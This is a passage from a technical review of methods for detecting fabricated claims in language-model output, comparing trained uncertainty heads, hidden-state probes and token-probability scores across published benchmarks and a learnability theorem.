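$$\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_{t,c}=\mathrm{FC}(\mathbf{F}_t)+\mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbb{1}(t\in c)$$

Here $\mathrm{FC}$ is the linear layer, $\mathbf{E}$ is the marker vector learned in training, and the last factor is 1 for tokens in the claim and 0 for all others.

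The vectors for the whole prompt and answer then go through a transformer encoder with one or two layers, which lets each token's vector draw on all the others. This is why attention to only a few preceding tokens can be enough, since the encoder can find patterns that extend across the text. Finally, UHead averages the encoder's output vectors, $\mathbf{h}_{t,c}$, over the tokens in the claim and passes the average through a two-layer classifier:

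$$u_c=\sigma\left(\mathrm{MLP}\left(\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t\in c}\mathbf{h}_{t,c}\right)\right)$$

The result, $u_c$, is the estimated probability that the claim is fabricated. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-v_c\ln u_c-(1-v_c)\ln(1-u_c)$$

where $v_c$ is 1 for a fabricated claim and 0 for a supported one. In one example, a model wrote that Madonna had won 20 Grammy Awards and a Golden Globe. UHead gave the Grammy claim, which is false, a score of 0.91, and the Golden Globe claim a score of 0.31. The losses would be $-\ln 0.91=0.09$ and $-\ln 0.69=0.37$, so in training the true claim would lead to the larger correction.

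Training changes only the head, which has about 10 million parameters. The language model is frozen, so its answers stay the same, whereas low-rank adapters can change them.

### Labelling 68,000 claims for $100

To get training data for Mistral 7B, Shelmanov and colleagues gave it 3,300 prompts asking for biographies. They chose fairly famous people, so that the model would know enough to write about them but still make plenty of mistakes. They did not insert artificial errors, because these may differ from the ones models actually make.

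GPT-4o then split the biographies into 68,241 atomic claims and labelled each one supported, unsupported or, if it was too general to check, unknown. It reasoned about each claim in writing before giving a one-word verdict. About 26% of the claims were false.

This labelling cost about $100, or three cents per biography, compared with the $0.70 per answer that Obeso and colleagues paid to have Claude search the web. Shelmanov and colleagues' pipeline has no search step, so its labels depend on GPT-4o's stored knowledge. In a check against human labels, GPT-4o was right on 97% of 97 English claims, 91% of Chinese claims, 89% of Russian claims and 83% of German claims. The German figure is not very reassuring, because 19% of those claims were false and labelling every claim as true would have been right about 81% of the time.

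### Results on eight subjects

Shelmanov and colleagues trained UHead on biographies and tested it on 100 new biographies and on 100 prompts from each of seven other subjects. They also trained Lookback Lens, SAPLMA and Factoscope on the same training biographies. Factoscope is a detector that uses hidden states and tracks how the model's preferred tokens change from layer to layer. The table gives PR-AUC for Mistral 7B.

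| Subject | Guessing | Best training-free score | SAPLMA | Lookback Lens | Factoscope | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.536 | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.660 |
| Cities | 0.205 | 0.368 | 0.435 | 0.449 | 0.468 | 0.487 |
| Films | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.344 | 0.466 |
| Inventions | 0.163 | 0.381 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.424 | 0.485 |
| Books | 0.110 | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.395 |
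| Artworks | 0.264 | 0.382 | 0.534 | 0.464 | 0.485 | 0.561 |
| Landmarks | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.350 | 0.257 | 0.279 | 0.340 |
| Events | 0.113 | 0.171 | 0.235 | 0.295 | 0.265 | 0.369 |

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) was the best training-free score on every subject except inventions and books, where the highest token entropy in the claim was ahead by less than 0.005. UHead beat the training-free scores on every subject, usually by far more than the reported error of about 0.02 to 0.04. Its lead over the other trained heads is less certain. SAPLMA was slightly ahead of UHead on landmarks and Factoscope was close behind it on cities, and both differences are within the error.

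Among the new subjects, many of the claims about films, inventions, books and artworks are probably biographical, because those prompts also ask about the cast, inventor, author or artist. But UHead also beat CCP on subjects whose prompts don't ask about a person, by 0.12 on cities, 0.14 on landmarks and 0.20 on events. Adding training texts on every subject except the one being tested changed no score by more than 0.02.

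Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar but weaker. UHead was the best method on six of the eight subjects, including biographies, where it scored 0.553 and CCP scored 0.429. It scored only 0.163 on events, above CCP (0.140) but below Lookback Lens (0.177).

The benefit mostly disappeared on question-answering datasets. UHead trained on biographies scored 0.359 on science questions from SciQ, compared with 0.314 for CCP. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.420, compared with 0.408 for perplexity. On medical questions from MedQUAD, it scored 0.555, slightly below the 0.561 for sequence probability.

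The comparison also leaves out the methods that sample several answers, such as semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. It therefore shows that UHead beats scores calculated from a single answer, but not that it beats every training-free method.

GPT-4o labelled both the training and test claims, so some of the trained heads' advantage may come from imitating its labelling, as with the probes of Obeso and colleagues. UHead's input does not include the words of a claim, which makes imitation harder, but the obscure details that a labeller tends to reject may still have recognisable probabilities and attention patterns. The human check covered 97 English claims, of which only about 16 were false, too few to rule out this explanation.

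### Are attention weights better than hidden states?

Shelmanov and colleagues compared inputs to the same head design, tuning the training settings separately for each input. The table shows PR-AUC for Mistral 7B on a validation set of biographies.

| Input | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.582 |
| Factoscope's inputs | 0.588 |
| Attention weights, token probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
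| Lookback Lens ratios | 0.609 |
| Attention weights | 0.617 |
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.642 |

Adding hidden states to UHead's usual inputs lowered its score from 0.642 to 0.589. A head can in principle ignore an unhelpful input, so the drop suggests overfitting rather than a lack of useful signal in the hidden states. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that hidden states contain more information than the token probabilities calculated from them. Extra information can be harmful when there are too few examples to learn what matters. The 68,241 claims came from only 3,300 biographies, so a flexible head could have memorised details about particular people. The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues has far fewer weights and was trained on a much wider range of topics, which may be why it did well with hidden states.

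This comparison used only biographies, so it does not test whether attention transfers better to new subjects, but the main results give some indication. The average scores over the seven other subjects were 0.44 for UHead, 0.37 for Factoscope, 0.35 for SAPLMA, 0.34 for Lookback Lens and 0.28 for CCP. SAPLMA, which uses only hidden states, transferred about as well as Lookback Lens, which uses only attention. UHead's better performance therefore seems to come from using detailed attention weights together with probabilities, and from a more flexible classifier. With the same inputs, a linear model scored 0.556 on the validation set, a simple neural network 0.626 and the transformer 0.642.

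UHead gains little from most attention heads. Shelmanov and colleagues ranked Mistral's 1,024 heads by how strongly their weights correlated with fabrication in the training data. UHead did as well with the top 128 (0.646) as with all of them (0.641), but its score fell to 0.585 with eight and 0.375 with one. The correlation was strongest for attention to the previous token. RAUQ relies on drops in this attention, and Vazhentsev and colleagues saw one when Llama-3.1-8B named the Sahara, instead of Antarctica, as the world's largest desert.

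UHead's training data also depend on a particular language model. Shelmanov and colleagues ran labelled biographies from Mistral through Gemma 2 9B and trained a head on Gemma's attention weights and probabilities. On biographies that Gemma had written, this head scored 0.435, compared with 0.461 for one trained on Gemma's own text and 0.307 for CCP. They describe the loss as substantial and recommend labelling new data for each model. But the drop is about the size of the reported error for similar tests, and most of the advantage over CCP remained, so reusing labels might be a reasonable way to save money.

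### From English to other languages

Shelmanov and colleagues also trained a head on English biographies by Gemma 2 9B and tested it on biographies in three other languages. The table gives PR-AUC.

| Language | Guessing | Best training-free score | SAPLMA | Lookback Lens | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.133 | 0.307 | 0.342 | 0.359 | 0.457 |
| Russian | 0.337 | 0.493 | 0.514 | 0.576 | 0.581 |
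| Chinese | 0.226 | 0.444 | 0.331 | 0.479 | 0.556 |
| German | 0.152 | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.390 | 0.455 |

UHead clearly outperformed the training-free scores in every language. In MBZUAI's article, Shelmanov suggests that fabrication may produce similar patterns inside a model regardless of the language. The results for the other heads partly support the case for attention. Lookback Lens was almost as good as UHead in Russian and beat the training-free scores in all three new languages. SAPLMA, which uses hidden states, was well below token entropy in Chinese but did as well as Lookback Lens in German. The German results are the least certain because GPT-4o's labels were least accurate there, although the human check of the labels used text from a Mistral model rather than from Gemma. *Gaokerena* (2026) adapts UHead to Persian medical text.

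### Uncertainty heads for reasoning steps

The same design can be used to look for mistakes in a chain of reasoning. *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared it with process reward models, which are separate language models trained to judge each step of a solution. These models usually have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while the uncertainty heads have fewer than 10 million. A wrong step in a proof is a different kind of error from an invented date, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about detecting fabrications.

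Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems, with each step on its own line. A judge model, given the correct final answer, then labelled each step as right or wrong. In one version the judge was a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and in the other Qwen3-8B judged its own steps. The head uses attention to the one to three preceding tokens and the scores of the most likely tokens, and averages its encoder's output over a step instead of a claim.

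They also tested Phi-4, a model from another family, on mathematics, planning tasks such as scheduling meetings, and general questions. The table gives PR-AUC for finding wrong steps.

| Method | Mathematics | Planning and questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.075 | 0.319 | 0.228 |
| Sequence probability | 0.111 | 0.391 | 0.286 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.300 | 0.538 | 0.448 |
| Best process reward model | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.474 |

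The head detected mistakes far better than sequence probability did, including on tasks absent from its training data. The reward model did better than the head on mathematics, the main subject of its training, and the two were equal elsewhere. The head and the reward model also seem to detect partly different mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, a head scored 0.529, a reward model scored 0.586, and a simple combination of the two scored 0.613.

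DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test steps, so heads trained on its labels could have scored well partly by learning its biases. Its labels agreed with human labels on 95% of about 17,000 steps from one mathematics dataset and on 87% to 99% of steps in smaller samples from other tasks. Ni and colleagues also found that heads trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels did about as well on average. This is better evidence against the concern, because those heads could not have learned DeepSeek-R1's biases from their training labels, although the two judges may make some of the same mistakes.

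A step score can also help choose between solutions. Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write several solutions to each problem, five for planning tasks and ten for the others, and scored each solution by its most doubtful step:

$$Q(\mathbf{r})=\min_t\,\bigl(1-U(r_t)\bigr)$$

where $U(r_t)$ is the head's uncertainty about step $t$. Picking the solution with the highest $Q$ raised average accuracy from 59.8% for a single attempt to 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for the best reward models. Always finding a correct solution when there was one would have given 72.1%, so both methods missed most of the possible improvement.

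A later version of the paper, which renames the heads ReProbe, includes a test on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as it reasons freely, without separating its steps. Using the trained head to choose among ten solutions raised average accuracy to 60.6%, from 52.8% for a single attempt, but using sequence probability also gave 60.6%. The head was better on mathematics (68.4% against 64.2%) and worse on general questions (48.9% against 55.3%). So even though a head can be much better than sequence probability at finding wrong steps, as it was for Phi-4, training on labelled data may add nothing overall for choosing a good answer.

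Better designs may be possible. *ChainUQ* (2026) criticises most trained heads for scoring an aggregate of the whole text without separating a conclusion from the reasoning behind it. Ni and colleagues found that the signal is spread unevenly within a step. When they replaced each token's inputs with an average, the final token had the largest effect on the score in about 40% of steps, and the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, did in about 2.5%.

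The later version also weakens the case for attention over hidden states. In detecting wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions, heads using hidden states had a PR-AUC of 0.604, against 0.559 for heads using attention and token scores. When the heads guided a search during the writing of each solution, hidden states led to higher accuracy with labels from DeepSeek-R1 (76.6% vs. 70.0%), but attention did better with Qwen3-8B's own labels (75.5% vs. 73.2%). The larger and more varied training set may have reduced the overfitting that led Shelmanov and colleagues to abandon hidden states. Ni and colleagues used heads trained on hidden states for the tests on free-form reasoning.

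## Does the advantage come from internal access or from labels?

Trained heads usually use both internal signals and labels, and either could explain their better results. If the advantage comes from internal signals, developers who can only see a model's output will always have weaker detectors. If it comes from labels, those developers could label some answers and train a detector on token probabilities.

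In principle, reading the hidden states can't make detection worse. The model computes the probability of each possible next token $v$ from the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at the top of the stack:

$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_v^\top\mathbf{h})}{\sum_{w}\exp(\mathbf{u}_w^\top\mathbf{h})}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_v$ is a fixed vector for the token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Any score calculated from these probabilities is also a function of $\mathbf{h}$, so the best detector that uses $\mathbf{h}$ is at least as good as the best one that uses the probabilities.

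Conversely, the complete list of probabilities generally determines almost everything about $\mathbf{h}$, because a vocabulary has over a hundred thousand tokens, while a hidden state of Llama-3.3-70B has only 8,192 numbers. Most of the information is lost later, when a detector reduces the list to one number such as the entropy. Earlier layers may also contain useful information that the top layer has dropped.

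This argument is only about the best possible detector, not how to find it. Entropy is one function of the hidden state, and researchers chose it because it has a sensible interpretation. Training uses labels to search for a better function, but with too few labels it can find a worse one. This may be why UHead's performance dropped when Shelmanov and colleagues added hidden states to its inputs.

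To separate the effect of internal access from the effect of labels, a study would need to test detectors with and without labels on both output signals and internal signals. Few studies include all four combinations.

### Ranking answers that the model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) tests whether a model's hidden states contain more factual knowledge than its output probabilities reveal. For each question, the paper takes every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often a score ranks the right one higher. This is like AUROC, but compares only answers to the same question. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some score that uses its hidden states does better than every score that uses only its output probabilities.

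One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" both count as right, and there are four wrong answers, so there are eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table shows some of the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Score | "Volvo Buses" | "Volvo" | "BMW" | "BMW Group" | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
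| Sequence probability | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 3 of 8 |
| P(True) | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma did not produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first.

The full test covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was missing, which it was for 64% of them. The probe ranked more answer pairs correctly than sequence probability, its length-normalised version or P(True) in all 12 combinations of model and subject. Its average relative advantage over the best of these was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above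 every wrong one, even though none of the model's sampled answers was right and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about facts that sequence probability doesn't reflect. The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts from its labels, because Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test set. It also needed few labels, since training on 1,000 questions worked almost as well as training on 2,000.

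However, the experiment does not separate the effect of internal access from the effect of labels. The probe learned from labelled answers to the same four kinds of question used in the test, while the output scores had no training. The definition of hidden knowledge also requires a comparison with every possible output score, but the study tried only three. A classifier like LARS, which takes the text and its token probabilities as input, might have narrowed the gap if trained on the same 2,000 questions.

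P(True) was the best output score in every setting and is the reason Llama's gap is so small. Asking a model whether an answer is true can therefore recover much of the information that sequence probability misses.

The probe improved accuracy only modestly when used to pick the best of the 1,000 sampled answers. Average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for sequence probability and 21.2% for greedy decoding. Detecting fabrications also requires comparing answers to different questions, and Gekhman and colleagues note that a score's performance on this task can differ substantially from its performance at comparing answers to the same question.

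### Reading hidden states without labels

If internal access were enough by itself, detectors that read hidden states without labels should beat scores based on output probabilities. EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope are three such detectors.

EigenScore is the score that INSIDE uses. The software samples several answers, averages the hidden states within each one to get a single vector, and computes a covariance matrix that describes how the vectors vary. The score is the average logarithm of the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure the spread in different directions:

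$$\mathrm{EigenScore}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\log_{10}\sigma_i$$

The software first adds 0.001 to the matrix's diagonal so that no singular value is zero. If one singular value is 1 and the other four are 0.001, the score is −2.4. If the answers differ more and those four values rise to 0.01, the score rises to −1.6. EigenScore therefore measures disagreement between samples, as semantic entropy does, but it compares vectors instead of meanings.

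Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two versions of each answer, one presented as correct and the other as incorrect. A probe reads the hidden states for the two versions and gives them probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$. Training minimises the average of

$$\min(p_0,p_1)^2+\bigl(p_0-(1-p_1)\bigr)^2$$

The first term penalises indecision, and the second penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. If $p_0$ is 0.9 and $p_1$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. But the loss is also 0.01 when $p_0$ is 0.1 and $p_1$ is 0.9, so training can't determine which end of the scale means true. The loss also doesn't use truth labels, so the probe could learn any other feature that differs consistently between the two versions.

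HaloScope starts with unlabeled answers, some true and some false. It finds the main directions in which the model's hidden states vary across these answers, uses them to guess which answers are fabricated, and trains a classifier on the guesses.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Li and colleagues included all three methods in OpenHalDet, which runs 16 detectors on the same answers from each model. They split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers by comparing them with references. Detectors that need several samples all used the same five.

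Of the methods that supposedly need no labels, only EigenScore used none. Li and colleagues used the training labels to decide which end of CCS's scale means fabricated. For HaloScope, they used labels to choose the number of directions, the end of the scale to use and the point at which to divide the guesses. The table shows the average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Labels used | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
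|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | none | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| EigenScore | none | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| CCS | to set the direction | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| HaloScope | to tune the settings | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SAPLMA | for all training | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND | for all training | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

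The first two detectors use output signals, and the other five read hidden states. Perplexity beat EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope on every model, but SAPLMA and MIND beat perplexity on every model. So detectors that read hidden states did worse than token probabilities when they had little help from labels and better when they had full labels.

The results for all 17 datasets are similar. EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope have a mean AUROC of 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.66 for the five scores based on output probabilities and 0.70 for the five detectors trained fully on labels. Labels don't guarantee good results, however. One of those five detectors, ICR Probe, reads features that summarise how attention and hidden states change between layers, and it averaged only 0.59 to 0.61, depending on the model.

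Self-evaluation, a version of P(True), shows that labels are not always necessary either. With Qwen3-8B, it closed about 70% of the gap between perplexity and SAPLMA on question answering, and with Qwen3-14B it matched SAPLMA. It was less useful for the two Llama models, where perplexity did better. A model computes its verdict from its own hidden states, so self-evaluation may be another way to use the information that a probe reads.

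Some of the numbers need caution:

- No detector has an AUROC below 0.5 on any dataset. Many are close to it, so chance alone should have put some below. Li and colleagues mention a shared rule for setting the direction of scores. If this rule reverses scores that point the wrong way on the test data, even a useless detector will look slightly better than guessing.
- HaloScope's results for the two Llama models agree to every printed digit on nine of the 17 datasets. This looks like a copying error, since the two models gave different answers.
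- For Qwen3-8B, every result on the HotpotQA dataset is a multiple of 1/128, so the test probably had only 64 or 128 pairs of a true and a false answer. Leaving this dataset out lowers self-evaluation from 0.77 to 0.74 and SAPLMA from 0.81 to 0.79, but does not change their order.

A more important limitation is that the trained heads were trained on labelled examples from every dataset in the test. They could learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong in each dataset, or which answers GPT-4o-mini tends to reject. Perplexity isn't trained on labels, so it could not use these patterns. The results therefore show how useful labels are when they come from the same source as the test questions, which is the most favourable case for a trained head.

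### Where token probabilities do as well

Even with this advantage, the trained heads did not always outperform perplexity. On Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages in many languages, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.79 with Llama-3.2-3B, while SAPLMA had 0.68 and no other trained head scored above 0.75. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, SAPLMA's AUROC was higher than perplexity's by only 0.01 with Qwen3-8B and 0.02 with Llama-3.1-8B, and it was lower by 0.04 with Llama-3.2-3B.

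This makes sense because the answer to a multiple-choice question is usually a letter. The model doesn't have to divide its probability among different wordings, so the main objection to token probabilities mostly doesn't apply.

SAPLMA's lead over perplexity also varied on questions with free-form answers. On TriviaQA, the two were almost equal for both Llama models, but SAPLMA was about 0.09 to 0.10 ahead for the Qwen models. On SQuAD v2, where the passage sometimes doesn't contain the answer, SAPLMA led by between 0.10 and 0.23. When the answer is missing, a model that picks a phrase from the passage may give it a high probability because the phrase appears in the prompt. A head trained on such questions can learn how the hidden states differ when there is no answer.

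The lead was also large for tool calls, in which a model must choose a function and fill in its inputs. SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93, and perplexity scored 0.66 to 0.83. These cases suggest that labels are most useful when a probable answer differs from a correct one, because the detector can learn from them what counts as an error in that task.

On some other tasks, sampling did better than any trained head. On summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an inference model scored 0.70, while the best trained head scored 0.62. On programs written by the same model, EigenScore scored 0.77 without labels, while SAPLMA scored 0.73.

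### Training on automatic targets

Some detectors learn from hidden states without anyone judging whether the training answers are true. The best known are semantic entropy probes, which are designed to predict semantic entropy from a single answer (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Semantic Entropy Probes*).

To train a semantic entropy probe, the software calculates the semantic entropy of each question from ten sampled answers. It then divides the questions into high and low entropy, choosing the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.2. A linear probe then learns to predict the group from one hidden state, taken either just before the answer begins or near its end. Training requires many samples but doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Once trained,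 the probe needs no extra samples, and the version that reads the earlier hidden state can run before the model generates an answer.

Kossen and colleagues tested these probes on four sets of questions with five models. On new tasks, these probes predicted errors better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, but not as well as the sampling methods. Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so it should be easier to find in hidden states than truth, which depends on facts outside the model.

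This is evidence that internal access has some value without truth labels, and it makes it less likely that the poor results of EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope reflect a general weakness of hidden states. But the probes are still trained to predict semantic entropy, so even a perfect probe would only reproduce it, including its low scores for false answers that a model repeats every time.

OpenHalDet includes a detector called a semantic entropy probe, but the detector's results don't show how well semantic entropy works as a training target. Li and colleagues list the probe as learning from semantic entropy, yet they describe fitting it to labels for correct and fabricated answers, which makes it an ordinary linear probe on two hidden states. Its average AUROC on question answering was 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.65 for Qwen3-8B and 0.66 for Llama-3.2-3B.

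The same problem affects MIND. Its original version creates training labels automatically, but Li and colleagues replaced these with their truth labels because the original procedure did not suit all of their tasks. MIND's good results in OpenHalDet therefore come from its classifier and are not evidence that its automatic labels work. The classifier is a small neural network that takes as input the last token's hidden state and the average hidden state over the answer.

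Weak supervision is closer to ordinary training, because software produces rough labels of whether each answer is true. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) produced two labels for each of about 15,000 answers that Llama-2-7B gave to questions from SQuAD v2.

For the first label, the software checks whether the response contains a reference answer. If not, it uses a small model to turn both texts into vectors and accepts the response if the vectors' similarity is at least 0.72. For questions without an answer, it searches the response for phrases such as "cannot determine". These rules are quick but crude. For example, if the reference were "Paris", the response "It was Lyon, not Paris" would pass as correct because it contains that word.

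The second label comes from Mistral-7B, which reads the passage, the question and the response and judges whether the passage supports the response. Salehmohamed and colleagues mainly used this label to train five classifiers on the hidden states from all 32 layers. The classifiers that used transformers did best. Once trained, they need neither the passage nor the judge.

Salehmohamed and colleagues describe this as distilling outside evidence into a detector. Nobody had to label the responses by hand, but people had written the reference answers for SQuAD v2, and the judge could see the passage. The method therefore still needs labels, though they take less work to produce.

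### Labels without hidden states

OpenHalDet has no detector that learns from labels but reads only output signals. LARS partly fills this gap. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, its AUROC was 0.12 higher than that of the average log-probability. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA led perplexity by 0.05 to 0.14 on question answering. The two studies used different answers and models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that labels can produce a gain of this size without hidden states.

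LARS also reads the words of the question and answer, so it may partly learn which answers look suspicious. A simpler approach uses labels only to decide how much to trust existing scores. Bouchard and Chauhan convert several scores to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means confident, and take a weighted average:

$$s=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

The scores can include token probabilities, agreement between sampled answers and a rating from another language model. The developer supplies graded answers, and the software chooses the score weights that work best on them. If an answer's scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 and the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the combined confidence is 0.56.

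In tests on question answering, the combined score usually beat each of its components. It has only one weight per component, so it can't learn which subjects a model handles badly. The labels help because the best component differed a lot between datasets, and without graded answers a developer would have to guess which one to rely on.

Labels therefore seem to explain more of the trained heads' advantage than internal access does. Methods that used hidden states without labels mostly did worse than token probabilities, and output signals improved considerably with labels. Internal access probably still helps when labels are available, because Gekhman and colleagues' probe identified right answers that the model almost never produced. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked well on other models' answers, so the hidden states need not come from the model that wrote the text. A cleaner test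 would train the same kind of classifier on the same labelled answers, once with token probabilities and text and once with hidden states.

### A theorem about labelled errors

There is also a theoretical argument for labels. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a particular definition of success, a detector that learns only from true statements usually can't succeed, but one that also learns from false statements labelled as false always can.

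In their framework, $K$ is the set of all true statements and $G$ is the set of statements that a language model can produce. The model fabricates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. The detector has a list of candidate sets that includes $K$, but no indication of which one is $K$. It receives the members of $K$ one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and it can check whether $G$ contains a given statement. After each step it outputs a verdict on whether the model ever fabricates. It succeeds if its verdicts are always right from some point on, even if it can't determine when it has reached that point.

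The framework builds on work that Gold began in the 1960s on learning languages from examples. In a simple example of the difficulty, in the style of that work, each positive whole number stands for a statement. The true statements are either the numbers from 1 up to some limit or all the positive whole numbers. The language model can produce every number, so it fabricates unless they are all true.

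An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly. This fits the set {1}, so a successful detector must eventually guess that the model fabricates. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every number appears, so they are all true and the model never fabricates. But the detector has guessed wrong infinitely often, so it has failed.

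Labelled errors solve the problem. If the true set is {1, 2}, the detector will eventually see the number 3 labelled "false". It then checks whether the model can produce 3, finds that it can, and correctly flags the model from then on. If every number is true, no number is labelled "false", so the detector never flags the model. The general proof uses the same procedure.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that, with only true examples, detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out $K$ from those examples. A learner that has found $K$ can check more and more of the model's statements against it. Conversely, a working detector can help a learner find $K$ if the learner treats each candidate set as a language model's output. The true examples rule out candidates that are missing a true statement, and the detector rules out those that contain a false one. Angluin showed in 1980 that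 few collections of candidate sets allow this kind of learning.

Some collections do, including one the paper gives as an example of impossibility, in which the true numbers are all the multiples of some unknown number. The example appears to be a mistake, because the learner can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. That divisor eventually equals the unknown number, which must appear because it is one of its own multiples. This does not affect the theorem.

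The theorem is only weakly connected to practical detectors. It concerns whether a model ever fabricates, and we already know that current language models do. A practical detector has to decide whether a particular answer is false, and it can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. The positive result also assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label. A detector with that information could look up any statement it had to judge. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need and whether the result holds if some labels are wrong.

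They also argue that an impossibility result in such a simple setting should carry over to harder, realistic ones. This is reasonable for simplifications that help the detector, such as unlimited computing time and error-free examples. But the framework also makes the task harder by representing a language model only as a set of statements, without the token probabilities, hidden states or repeated samples that practical detectors use. The theorem therefore does not rule out detection by entropy or by disagreement between samples, neither of which learns from true statements.

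For these reasons, the paper's conclusion that expert labels are "fundamentally necessary" for detection goes further than its proof. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying an easier task, in which the detector only has to determine whether the density of fabrications exceeds some threshold. This task would be closer to practical use, but they do not settle whether true examples alone would be enough for it.

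## Do published comparisons measure fabrication?

The studies that favour trained heads use collections of true and fabricated answers. If the two groups also differ in style, length or author, a detector can reach a high AUROC without detecting fabrication. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue in *PARALLAX* that such differences explain much of the field's apparent progress. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and repeated a few of the tests on two of the datasets with eleven other models.

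### When the dataset supplies the answer

In four of the six datasets, the model under test reads a question with an existing answer instead of writing its own, and the detector uses the resulting hidden states. One of these datasets is HaluEval, with 250 true and 250 fabricated answers in this test. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the automatically generated fabrications, while the true answers presumably come from the original question sets. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by learning to recognise ChatGPT's style.

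To check for shortcuts, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a score that ignores the model entirely. It represents the fabricated answer and the reference answer as word counts, with more weight on rare words, and measures their overlap:

$$s=\cos\bigl(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{fabricated}}),\,\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{reference}})\bigr)$$

The word-overlap score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

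Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the prompts in these datasets contain both the correct and the fabricated answer, so a detector could exploit the differences between them. But *aiXamine* (2025), which also uses HaluEval to test models, describes each prompt as containing only one of them. The equal split into true and fabricated items fits *aiXamine*'s description better, because a prompt with both answers would have no obvious label.

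The difference matters because the word-overlap score uses the reference answer. If the prompt also includes that answer, the model's hidden states may reflect the same comparison. If it doesn't, an AUROC of 0.98 mainly shows that wrong answers contain different words from right ones. A classifier trained only on the words of the answer would have been a better test for shortcuts.

Better evidence comes from DRIFT, a trained probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce. DRIFT averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way up the model. For each of the six pairs of layers $a$ and $b$, it computes

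$$\phi_{ab}=\left[\mathbf{h}^{(b)}-\mathbf{h}^{(a)},\ \cos(\mathbf{h}^{(a)},\mathbf{h}^{(b)}),\ \lVert\mathbf{h}^{(b)}-\mathbf{h}^{(a)}\rVert\right]$$

A logistic regression combines the change in the hidden state, the similarity in direction, and the size of the change into a score. For Llama-3.3-70B, its input is 49,164 numbers.

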